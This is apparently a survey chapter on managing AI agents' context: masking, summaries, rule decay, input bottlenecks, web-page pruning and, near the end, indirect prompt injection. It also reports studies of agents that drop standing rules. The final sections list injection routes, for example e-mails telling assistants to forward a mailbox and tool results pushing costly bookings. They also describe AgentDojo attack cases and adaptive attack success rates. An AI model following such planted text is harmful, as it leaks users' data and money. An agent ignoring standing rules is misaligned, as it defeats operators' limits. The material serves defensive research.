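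The agent loses whatever the summariser leaves out, and by turn 52 a detail from turn 5 has been summarised twice. Garrit (2026) points out in *Don't trust large context windows* that coding agents with automatic compaction summarise only when the session is already long, so the model writes the summary from the same long context that made it necessary. Garrit prefers to start a new session with a specification written by hand.

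Neither masking nor summarising reliably removes the agent's own mistakes. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, retells a case from Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the model played the original version of a Pokémon game. To get past a guard, the player must bring lemonade in that version and tea in a later remake. The model became convinced that it needed tea and spent many hours looking for it. Masking would have kept that belief, because it keeps all the agent's reasoning. A summariser might have detected the error, but it could also have recorded "find the tea" as pending work.

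### Masking compared with summaries

Lindenbauer and colleagues compared the two techniques on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a task if its changes pass the project's tests. They ran SWE-agent, an open-source program for coding agents, with up to 250 turns per task and a window of ten turns for both techniques. They tested three models and ran two of them both with and without a "thinking" mode, which lets the model reason at more length before it acts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with 95% intervals, and the average cost per task in dollars.

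| Model | Solved: full history | Solved: masking | Solved: summaries | Cost: full / masking / summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ± 3.3 | 15.0 ± 3.1 | 16.0 ± 3.3 | 1.12 / 0.55 / 0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0 ± 3.7 | 24.6 ± 3.8 | 24.8 ± 3.9 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ± 4.3 | 54.8 ± 4.4 | 53.8 ± 4.2 | 1.29 / 0.61 / 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ± 4.1 | 35.6 ± 4.2 | 36.0 ± 4.1 | 0.41 / 0.18 / 0.24 |
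| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4 ± 4.3 | 36.4 ± 4.2 | 31.4 ± 4.0 | 0.56 / 0.24 / 0.25 |

Masking cut costs by 51% to 57% in four of the five configurations. In the fifth, Qwen3-32B with thinking, half the sessions ended within 15 turns, so there was little old output to remove.

The effect on accuracy is much less clear. Averaged over the five configurations, masking changed the share of tasks solved by less than 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence that the agents mostly did not need old tool output, but it does little to show that removing it makes them more reliable. The intervals also include modest harm. For Qwen3-32B without thinking, the plausible effect of masking ranges from a loss of five points to a gain of one.

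Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking is the exception. Masking lowered its rate by 4.0 points (interval −7.8 to −0.2), and summaries lowered it by 9.0 (−13.0 to −5.2). These results don't fit the paper's conclusion that both techniques save money "without significantly reducing downstream performance". The masking result is only just significant and could be chance, since the study made ten such comparisons, but the loss from summaries is too large to explain that way. Thinking raised Gemini's rate by 7.6 points with the full history but by only 0.8 with masking. This doesn't establish that models which reason more need more of their history, because the thinking version of Qwen3-32B lost nothing.

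Summaries also tended to make sessions longer. Gemini with thinking turned off took an average of 52 turns with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. The researchers suspect that summaries hide signs of failure that would otherwise lead the agent to stop. When they also asked the summariser to criticise the agent's progress, the agent solved no more of the 150 tasks tested, and sessions became even longer. Writing the summaries also raised the cost of a task by up to 7%.

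Combining masking and summaries worked slightly better. The program masked old output from the start, waited many more turns than before to write a summary, and gave the summariser the unmasked text. On 50 tasks with Qwen3-Coder, this cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone. The reported gain of 2.6 percentage points in tasks solved is about one task. With the original, shorter interval between summaries, the combination no longer saved money.

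### What masking costs when old text is cheap to reread

These savings depend on how a provider charges for text it has already processed. Masking changes the prompt $M$ turns from the end, so the provider must reprocess everything after that point. Tech Adventures in Business Central's *Context is a voting chamber* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 prices of $5.00 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million for unchanged text that the provider has stored.

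This example again assumes turns of 1,000 tokens and ignores the charges for output and storage. After 50 turns with the full history, the next call reads 49,000 stored tokens and 1,000 new ones, for about 3 cents. If masking keeps a ten-turn window, the call reads only about 6,000 stored tokens but processes 10,000 at full price, for about 5 cents. By this rough calculation, masking becomes cheaper per call only after about 105 turns.

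Developers whose providers give a large discount on stored text may not see the measured savings. A program can avoid most of the extra charge by masking in batches. If it clears twenty old observations every twenty turns instead of one every turn, the early part of the prompt stays identical between batches, so the discount still applies.

### When an agent needs the old output

One objection to masking is that it can remove file contents a coding agent still needs. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument against a method, taken from web search agents, that discards all earlier tool responses once the context passes a set size. A search agent can often move on from a page it has read, but a programming task depends on the current state of many files. An agent that has lost their contents and the error logs must read them again or risk inventing code that doesn't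 exist.

Song and colleagues didn't run a coding agent with discarded output to test this claim. Lindenbauer and colleagues provide indirect evidence, because their masking also discards file contents, except those from the last ten turns. If agents had to reread files constantly, masking should have lengthened their sessions. With thinking turned off, it lengthened sessions by 13% for Qwen3-32B but shortened them for Gemini. Ten turns seem to have been enough for most of these tasks.

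How much recent tool output an agent needs to keep depends on the surrounding program. When the researchers moved the ten-turn window to OpenHands, another program for coding agents, performance fell sharply. With a window of 58 turns, masking again performed as well as summaries. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts at a command in the history, while SWE-agent removes some of them, so ten turns of OpenHands history contain less useful information. The test covered only 50 tasks, but it supports a weaker form of the objection, that masking is harmless only if the window is long enough and that a developer can't copy the right length from someone else's agent.

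Song and colleagues propose summarizing older turns instead and keeping recent ones in full. Their method adds a new summary for each block of turns and leaves earlier summaries unchanged, so no detail is rewritten repeatedly. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified with two large Chinese models.

| | MiniMax-M2.1: full history → summaries | GLM-4.7: full history → summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved (%) | 68.4 → 69.8 | 66.2 → 65.8 |
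| Input tokens per task (millions) | 2.8 → 1.6 | 3.5 → 2.3 |
| Longest context (thousands of tokens) | 55 → 29 | 63 → 33 |
| Turns | 82 → 93 | 97 → 120 |

Out of 500 tasks, one model solved seven more and the other solved two fewer, differences well within the range of chance. Input fell by 42% and 36%, and both models took more turns. Song and colleagues interpret the extra turns as deeper exploration, but the extra turns could equally be the elongation that Lindenbauer and colleagues found, or the rereading that the objection predicts, since a summary of a file also leaves out most of its lines. Summaries did not measurably help SWE-Master itself, the 32-billion-parameter model the team had trained. The team attributes this to the model's smaller size.

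Neither study compared masking and summaries on the same 2026 model. On the available evidence, masking with a tuned window is the better default for coding agents, because it's simpler and did at least as well as summaries. Summaries are more useful for sessions so long that even a masked history would outgrow the context window.

### Facts and counts across a session

Fixing a bug rarely requires every turn of a session, but answering some questions does. OpenRouter tested five small models on long simulated sessions in late 2026. The models could still recall single facts and a prohibition from early in the session, but they became worse at counting events spread across it. With compaction, correct answers rose from 49 to 54 out of 60.

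Five more correct answers is weak evidence, because even if compaction corrected five answers and spoiled none, chance would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time. OpenRouter may also benefit commercially if developers trust small models with long sessions. Still, the difference between recalling and counting makes sense, because one sentence of a summary can preserve a single fact, while a count depends on every event. A summariser can help by keeping a running total, but if it misses one event, the total is wrong and the agent no longer has the record to check it against.

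### Rules that fade

An agent that can recall a rule may still not follow it. Agents are often given standing rules that apply throughout a task, such as never to edit the tests. *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (Anand, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that checks company records for days. Its context fills up, the rules it started with drop out, and it keeps working without any error message until an audit weeks later. There is some experimental evidence that agents can also break rules that are still in their context.

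In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) had 12 models investigate a simulated server fault. At turn 2, each model read a policy file with eight rules about the form of its answers. Three rules required something, such as an incident number, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. Routine requests followed until, at a turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed summary of the incident. A program then checked the summary against each rule.

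Gamage recorded results for each rule with four models. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed each rule at turns 5 and 25, with 30 runs per figure. The fourth model, Google's Gemma 4, followed every rule in all of these runs.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with a status line | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
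| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| No use of "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 |

In the paper's main result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while the same answers always included the incident number. But the paper's table doesn't fully support its general claim that prohibitions fade and requirements persist. Compliance with most prohibitions stayed at 87% or more, and the large declines were limited to the bullet-point rule for Mistral and Qwen and the code-block rule for Mistral. Qwen also left the required audit tag out of most of its answers, both early and late.

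Models may instead break rules that go against a strong habit. A request for a detailed technical summary tends to produce bullet points, while avoiding the word "however" is easy. Gamage rated the incident number and the bullet-point rule as equally hard, but didn't measure how often each model would have used bullet points without the rule.

Gamage's explanation is that the policy file gets less of the model's attention as other text piles up. In a second version of the test, the program added 20 descriptions of cloud computing tools, or about 10,000 tokens. With these descriptions, Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 was 50%, compared with 73% without them, and Qwen's was 10%, compared with 60%. In the two models that Gamage also tested with neutral descriptions of similar length, at least 62% of the effect came from the content of the cloud descriptions rather than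 their length. Neither of those two models was among the four with results for each rule.

The agents may also have been copying themselves. Each answer with an incident number gives the model an example to follow, whereas an answer without bullet points shows no visible sign of the rule against them. Once the model has used bullet points, its history contains examples of breaking that rule. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't separate this copying from fading attention. The difference matters for input limits because masking leaves the agent's earlier answers in place, including the bad examples, while compaction would remove them.

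It's uncertain how far the result applies to security rules. Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a ban on revealing internal server names, but tested only formatting rules. Models are trained not to disclose passwords but aren't trained to avoid bullet points, so they could follow security rules for longer. Compliance also didn't decline in every case. Without added tool descriptions, GPT-4.1 broke at least one rule in 10% of runs at turn 5 and 3% at turn 25.

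### Keeping rules outside the trimmed history

Masking and compaction can strengthen a standing rule's effect or delete the rule, depending on where it is in the context. Both techniques, as Lindenbauer and colleagues describe them, keep the system's instructions $s$ and the user's request $u$ word for word. If the rule is in either of these, trimming leaves less text between it and the agent's next action, which should help if competing text causes the rule's influence to fade.

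A rule that arrived later has no such protection. In Gamage's experiment, the policy file was a tool result from turn 2, so masking with a ten-turn window would have replaced it with a placeholder after turn 12. With compaction, the rule remains only if the summariser includes it. If it does, the rule moves closer to the end of the context and may work better than before. But a summariser that has to be concise could drop the rule, or weaken "never edit the tests" to "user prefers tests unchanged". The same can happen to a limit that the user sets halfway through a session.

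Pinning avoids this by keeping the rules in a separate list $P$, which the program copies into every prompt without change:

$$c_t = (s,\ u,\ P,\ S,\ T_{t-M+1},\ \dots,\ T_t).$$

When the operator or the user states a rule, the program adds it word for word to the list $P$. The summariser can read $P$ but not edit it, and only the person who made a rule can remove it. The program has to choose what goes in $P$ by who wrote it. If the summariser could add any sentence that looked like a rule, someone could plant an instruction in a web page and have the program repeat it to the agent at every step.

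Pinning keeps the rule in the context, but the models in Gamage's test broke rules that were still there. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions regularly, at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. The abstract says this restores compliance, but the paper reports no experiment on it. By those points, compliance with the bullet-point rule has already dropped to 50%, so an operator who needs a rule to hold every time would have to restate it much sooner. Repeating $P$ at the end of every prompt would add perhaps a hundred tokens per call and leave the stored text before it unchanged. The gains from repeating a mathematics problem at the end of a long text suggest that this could work, though following a prohibition is a different task.

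A program can enforce some rules regardless of what remains in the agent's context. For example, it can reject an answer that contains bullet points or block edits to the folder that holds the tests.

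## Training agents to act on fewer observations

Masking and compaction limit what reaches a trained model. A developer can also restrict an agent's inputs during training, so that it learns to act on less information. Researchers tried this on driving programs, video games and simulated robots before language-model agents were common. They call the rule that turns observations into actions a policy.

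### How extra input misleads an imitator

A policy trained by imitation learns from records of what an expert saw and did. Giving it more input can make it worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two driving policies trained on the same records. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same view with the dashboard covered. Both policies fit the records well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well on the road, because the other has learned to brake when the light is on.

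Training rewards this mistake because it scores a policy on how often it agrees with the expert. Suppose a record has 1,000 frames and the expert brakes once, for 50 frames. At each frame, the light shows whether the brake was on a moment earlier. A policy that copies the light is wrong only when braking starts and when it ends, so it agrees with the expert 99.8% of the time. A policy that looks for pedestrians may well score lower. But when the light-copying policy drives, there is no expert to start braking, so the light stays off and the policy never brakes.

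De Haan and colleagues tested the effect of adding the previous action to a policy's input in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a number in the corner of the screen. Policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those that didn't, or never did. In Pong, the policy with the number predicted the expert's moves on new records more accurately than the policy without it, but scored lower when it played.

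They also cite results from Wang and colleagues, who tested driving policies in a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that did not, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation). A developer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the policy that drove worse. None of these tests involved an adversary.

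Their remedy is to learn which inputs to hide. If an observation $X$ has $n$ separate parts, a mask $G$ of $n$ zeros and ones determines which parts the policy receives:

$$\pi_G(X) = f(X \odot G,\ G).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each part is multiplied by its zero or one. The researchers train one network $f$ with randomly chosen masks, then let it act with different masks and keep the mask that earns the most reward. In the two control tasks, they found the right inputs after tens of attempts. But the method depends on being able to separate the inputs. When the researchers blended the three numbers that describe one task, the final reward fell from −137 to −145.

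The problem has persisted since these experiments. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes it as a standing hazard and lists recent cases, including robot policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. Researchers disagree about what to call the problem, and some attribute the failures to the policy's own actions changing what it sees. Each case has needed either its own fix or repeated, burdensome questions to the expert. In one variety, a policy that sees its history learns to repeat its last action. This resembles the self-copying that may explain the bullet points in Gamage's experiment.

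### A price on each bit

An information bottleneck lets the policy use any part of the observation but penalizes it for each bit it uses, whereas a mask either passes or blocks each input. A lane-keeping system, for example, receives millions of bits from its camera but needs only a few bits describing the car's position in the lane.

In *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), an encoder $\phi$ turns each observation $o_t$ into a code $z_t$, and the policy chooses its action $a_t$ from the code alone. A predictor $m$ guesses the next code from the previous code and action. Training looks for

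$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(o_t,a_t)\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\log \phi(z_t\mid o_t)-\log m(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)\Big]\le C.$$

The left side is the total reward $r$, with later rewards counting slightly less because $\gamma$ is just below 1. On the right, $\log\phi$ measures how precisely the observation fixes the code, and $\log m$ gives a refund for whatever the predictor already expected. The difference is the information the policy had to take from the new observation, and $C$ is its budget. During training, a price $\lambda$ per bit enforces the budget, so the policy in effect earns

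$$\tilde r_t = r(o_t,a_t) - \lambda\big(\log\phi(z_{t+1}\mid o_{t+1})-\log m(z_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big).$$

If the encoder is certain of a code to which the predictor gave a probability of one in eight, the observation uses three bits. If the predictor was also certain of that code, the observation uses none. The training program raises $\lambda$ when the policy is over its bit budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget.

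A policy can also save bits by avoiding situations that are hard to predict. In a driving simulation, policies with tight bit budgets overtook fewer cars and stayed farther behind the car ahead. This may be desirable in a car, but it means the limit changes what the agent does as well as what it observes.

On a simulated walking task with 0.3 bits per observation, the method scored 3,562. A bottleneck with a memory scored 1,978, and simpler bottlenecks scored about 530. These figures show how well each method uses a small budget. Robustness required separate tests, whose results the paper presents as curves:

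- **Missing observations (chance).** The researchers dropped each observation with a probability from 0 to 1, using budgets of 0.1 and 3 bits on two tasks. With nothing missing, all methods scored about the same. As more went missing, the compressed policies kept more of their reward, because the predictor could fill the gaps.
- **Heavier bodies and slippery ground (chance).** Compressed policies for a four-legged robot coped better than an uncompressed one with both changes.
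- **Altered observations (adversary).** An attacker that could calculate which small changes would hurt the policy most altered every observation. Policies that used fewer bits earned more.
- **Altered physical state (adversary).** The same kind of attacker nudged the robot itself, from 20 starting states per policy. Robots that used three bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.

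The last two tests used adaptive attacks, but the attacker could make only small numerical changes. Someone who writes an e-mail to an agent can choose every word, and may put the attack in the information the agent needs to keep. Eysenbach and colleagues claim only "a modicum of robustness" and note that policies limited to few bits often get less reward on the tasks they were trained for.

A policy that stops taking observations and relies on its predictor provably loses at most $R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$ in expected reward, where $R_{\max}$ is the highest total reward possible and $C$ is measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). With $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is informative only for policies that take in less than about 0.03 bits per step. The policies in the robustness tests used at least 0.1 bits per step, so the evidence for those results is only experimental.

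### Ten patches of an image

The agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) divides each image into 529 overlapping patches, scores them by importance, and always keeps only the ten highest-scoring. The part of the agent that chooses actions receives only the positions of these patches, not their contents. In a car-racing game, the agent mostly selected patches along the edge of the road.

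The researchers then changed the scenery but kept everything the agent needed, and did not retrain it. The table gives average scores over 100 races, and a score of 900 counts as solving the game. The other three agents received the whole image.

| Agent | Original | Colours changed | Black bars at the sides | Red blob on the grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patches | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| World model | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |
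| Genetic algorithm | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
| PPO, a standard learning method | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |

The bars reduced the world model's performance the most, probably because it had learned to reconstruct the whole image, including the scenery. The agents differ in size and training method, so the comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from seeing less.

The patch-selecting agent failed when a change to the image could displace useful patches from the ten it selected. When the researchers drew a false lane beside the real one, the agent crossed into it and drove there. With a cat video as the background, it attended to the cat. With random noise as the background, its score fell to −58, and every patch it chose was noise. Retraining with the noise helped, but tighter limits gave lower average scores: 452 with five patches, 577 with ten and 660 with twenty. None of these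 changes was designed as an attack, but the false lane suggests that an adversary could mislead a selector that looks for road markings by forging them.

### Clutter in front of robots

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. *Distracted Robot* (2025) tested five such models in scenes with randomly chosen household objects added, leaving out any object that would have made the instruction ambiguous. It found that clutter can lead a robot to reach for the wrong objects before it grasps the right one. *TAG* (2026) analyzed failures and found that the robot's movement was often plausible but ended slightly off target or at the wrong object.

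*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026) presents a program that hides visual clutter from a robot's policy. The program uses the instruction to identify the relevant objects, then paints background over others that could distract the policy. For "put spoon on towel", it keeps the spoon, the towel and the robot's arm. The policy does not need retraining.

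*TAG* leaves the clutter visible. It compares the action the policy outputs for the normal image with the one it outputs when the target object has been erased, and uses the difference to steer the robot. This reduced wrong-object grasps and near misses on standard benchmarks.

Hiding clutter can't help if the policy ignores the instruction. *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding* (2025) reports a test that asked the robot for one object when only a different one was on the table. Over 20 trials for each pair of objects, current models tended to grasp the object that was there.

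Objects that the instruction doesn't name can still be relevant to the task. In one experiment in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025), other objects surround the target so tightly that the robot has to push them aside before it can grasp anything. A program that painted those objects out of the image would leave the robot planning a grasp through things it couldn't see, though the experiment didn't test such a program. These robot studies concern ordinary clutter, not objects that an adversary has arranged.

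### Pruned web pages

Web agents have a similar problem with long pages. In WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, the code of a page is 40,000 to 500,000 tokens long, so many agents instead read the accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's contents and controls that is about a tenth as long.

*FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan et al., 2025) shortens the outline further. At each step, a small language model reads the user's goal and the numbered lines of the outline, and picks the lines the agent may need. The agent receives those lines and a count of the lines removed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4.1-mini as the filter. On average, the filter removed at least half of the text. The standard errors are 2 to 3 points.

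| Model that acts | WorkArena: full → pruned | WebArena: full → pruned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.6 → 51.5 | 36.5 → 32.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.7 → 52.7 | 44.6 → 39.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 27.0 → 33.9 | 22.0 → 22.0 |

With GPT-5-mini, a better filter, GPT-4.1 scored 53.2% and 39.6%, about the same as with the full outline, and Qwen's score on WorkArena rose to 38.2%. Each of Claude's losses is small enough to be due to chance, but Kerboua and colleagues traced most of its failures to a filter that returned too little for Claude to understand the page. They also cite a 2025 finding that stronger models can benefit from seeing a page's full code, while weaker ones hallucinate more as the input grows. So pruning seems to improve reliability mainly when the model is weak.

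In *Prune4Web* (2025), a three-billion-parameter model found the right page element 46.8% of the time on unpruned pages and more than 80% of the time with a trained pruning system. The test used saved pages and told the model the correct next step, so it measured a narrower skill than completing a task.

Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) measured how few page elements have to be removed before an agent fails in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*. They took successful runs, removed the page elements the agent had reported using, and ran it again. If it failed twice, they searched for the smallest removal that still caused the failure. On WorkArena, the smallest removal was a single element in 80% of cases.

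Such losses add up over a task. If a filter keeps everything the agent needs at 98% of steps, and the agent can't recover from an omission, it will complete a 15-step task only 74% of the time. Some omissions are also hard to foresee. Filters that search for text resembling the goal missed a control whose label shared no words with the goal.

Enomoto and colleagues compared 11 methods of pruning pages before an agent reads them. The best compromise between speed and success rate was a short program that a language model had improved through repeated trials on training examples from the same benchmark. It kept about a fifth of each page. On WorkArena, the agent took 30 seconds per step instead of 66 but retained only 84% of its original success rate. On a second benchmark, it was 3.1 times as fast and retained 89%. Using a large language model to choose which elements to keep preserved more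 of the important ones but could take over 100 seconds per page, longer than reading the full page. Neither these tests nor those in the table above involved an adversary.

### Pruned pages under attack

Kerboua and colleagues also planted attacks in 114 tasks on a copy of Reddit. They used banners and pop-ups with instructions to visit another address, and a third attack that replaced the user's goal with a similar one. Both versions of the GPT-4.1 agent in the table had a prompt warning them about attacks, but only one had the filter.

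| Attack | Attack success: warning only → with filter (%) | Tasks completed: warning only → with filter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.9 → 51.8 |
| Banner | 32.1 → 0.9 | 39.2 → 42.1 |
| Pop-up | 73.4 → 1.0 | 0.8 → 2.0 |
| Similar goal | 44.7 → 0.9 | 33.6 → 47.4 |

For banners and false goals, the filter blocked nearly every attack and the agent completed more tasks. For pop-ups, the filter blocked the attack, but the agent still completed almost no tasks. The pop-up covered the page until someone closed it, and the filter removed the close button because it contained the malicious text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted every pop-up with the warning alone and completed 20.2% of the tasks. With the filter, it completed 1.8%.

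The few banner attacks that succeeded were mostly on nearly empty pages, such as error messages, where the filter had little else to select. The attack texts were also fixed in advance. An attacker who could see what the filter removed might write a line that looked essential to the task, or give instructions to the filter itself, since it is a language model reading the same untrusted page.

*Prismata* (2026) selects page content by origin instead of relevance. Before the agent sees a page, it labels each part by where it came from, removes the parts that the task's policy doesn't allow, and makes some of the remaining controls read-only. If a task can be completed without any untrusted content, the filtered page contains no injection, no matter how persuasive the original page was. But if the user asks for a summary of strangers' comments, the agent has to read them, along with any injections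 they contain.

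## How outside text can take over an agent

An agent that summarises strangers' comments must treat any instruction in a comment as content to report, not a command to follow. Language models usually do this but have no reliable way to do it, and attackers write text designed to make them follow the instruction instead.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

A prompt reaches the model as a single row of tokens. The system's instructions, the user's request and every observation follow one another, and the model computes the probability of the next token from the whole row:

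$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n).$$

This expression does not record who wrote each token. Programs put special markers around each part of the prompt to show where the user's message ends and a tool result begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model has learned to respect them only from examples, so an attacker can look for wording that those examples did not cover. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as the lack of "a formal way to distinguish instructions from data".

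Database programmers faced a similar problem and largely solved it. If a website pastes a visitor's name into a database command, the visitor can type a name that contains another command. The usual fix is to send the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. An ordinary language model has no equivalent way to receive instructions and data separately.

Strictly separating instructions from data wouldn't suit every task. *ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to do what Alice asked in her e-mail. An agent that treats the e-mail purely as data can't carry out that request. The user has given Alice some authority, and the agent has to judge how much. That authority probably covers a request to move a meeting and doesn't cover a request for the user's passwords, but many requests are less clear, and confirming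 that Alice wrote the e-mail wouldn't settle them.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first systematic account of these attacks, which they called indirect prompt injection, in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). Earlier discussion had mostly concerned users who typed instructions to override a system's own. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where the model will later retrieve it and never takes part in the conversation. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on real products, including the chat mode of Microsoft's Bing search engine.

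### Routes into the context

Agents now take in text from many more places. Weng and colleagues list retrieved documents, tool results, tool descriptions, memory, messages from other agents, and installed skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads for one type of work. Web pages and e-mail normally arrive as tool results, but they have their own rows here because strangers can easily put text in them.

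| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Web page | Hidden text on a plumber's site tells visiting agents to recommend that plumber. |
| E-mail | A stranger's message tells any assistant that reads it to forward the mailbox. |
| File | A shared spreadsheet has an instruction in a cell far below the data. |
| Tool description | A new calendar tool comes with a note that the agent must send it every message first. |
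| Tool result | A hotel service returns its prices with an instruction to book the most expensive room. |
| Memory | A note saved last week says that the plumber has a new account number. |
| Installed skill | A guide to writing reports includes a step that sends each report to an outsider. |
| Message from another agent | A research agent reads a malicious page and repeats its instruction in a summary. |

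These routes add text to different parts of the history $h_t$. Tool descriptions usually enter with the system's instructions $s$, so a limit on observations does not cover them. Dhouib and colleagues studied a setting in which observations were the only outside text. That setting fits an agent whose operator wrote every tool and skill, but not an agent that installs them from strangers. An injected note in memory can outlast the task in which the agent saved it, because starting a new session clears the context but not the note.

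The damage depends on what the agent can access. In its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says any agent that can both read private data and act for the user is exposed. The programmer Simon Willison calls a similar combination "the lethal trifecta": private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out.

### AgentDojo

Much of the research on defences relies on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own tools and data. A user task is an ordinary request, and an injection task is something an attacker wants the agent to do. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace gives 629 security cases.

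| Environment | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (e-mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

The benchmark inserts the attacker's text at placeholders in the data, in places that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent will read during the task. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. Some user tasks need up to 18 tool calls.

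The main attack in the original tests was a message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. The benchmark can also run several attacks on the same case and count a success if any works, which approximates an attacker who chooses the best one each time.

A short program checks the agent's answer and the final state of the environment to decide whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that took over the agent might also take over the judge. Their measure of utility under attack is stricter than the one Dhouib and colleagues use, since the agent must complete the user's task without harmful side effects. A run in which the assistant reports the right amount but also forwards the mailbox counts as a failure.

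The best models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack, and attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a second model to detect injections lowered the attack success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. The researchers suggest this is because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. A low attack success rate may therefore reflect an agent's lack of ability, and could rise when the operator switches to a more capable model.

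Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. They warned against treating their own attacks as a fixed test, because it is easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack. Weng and colleagues object that AgentDojo's requests already specify the right action and that its injections have nothing to do with the surrounding text. The first objection is overstated, since an agent can't pay a bill from a file without reading the amount, but the second matters a great deal for input limits.

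### Attack success rates in late 2026

Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, includes two tests that the security firm Gray Swan developed, one with fixed attacks and one with adaptive attacks.

For the fixed test, Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks from public competitions, choosing ones that worked against several models. They cover 37 scenarios in which an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. For the adaptive tests, a program called Shade refined its attacks through repeated trials on 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts at each. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for models with thinking turned on. The columns for Shade give the share of all attempts that succeeded. The probe in the last column is a safeguard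 that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Fixed attacks, 1 attempt | Fixed attacks, 15 attempts | Shade, older version | Shade, stronger version | Stronger version, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.26 | 56.87 | 12.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 9.70 | 86.87 | 34.09 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 4.8 | 2.68 | 90.93 | 18.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 0.30 | 19.47 | 15.76 |

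The fixed attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only five of 7,124 runs (0.1%). The stronger version of Shade succeeded in more than half of its attempts against the same model and found at least one working attack in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but at least one attack still succeeded in 36 scenarios. Probes that would protect well against a single attempt would therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can make 200.

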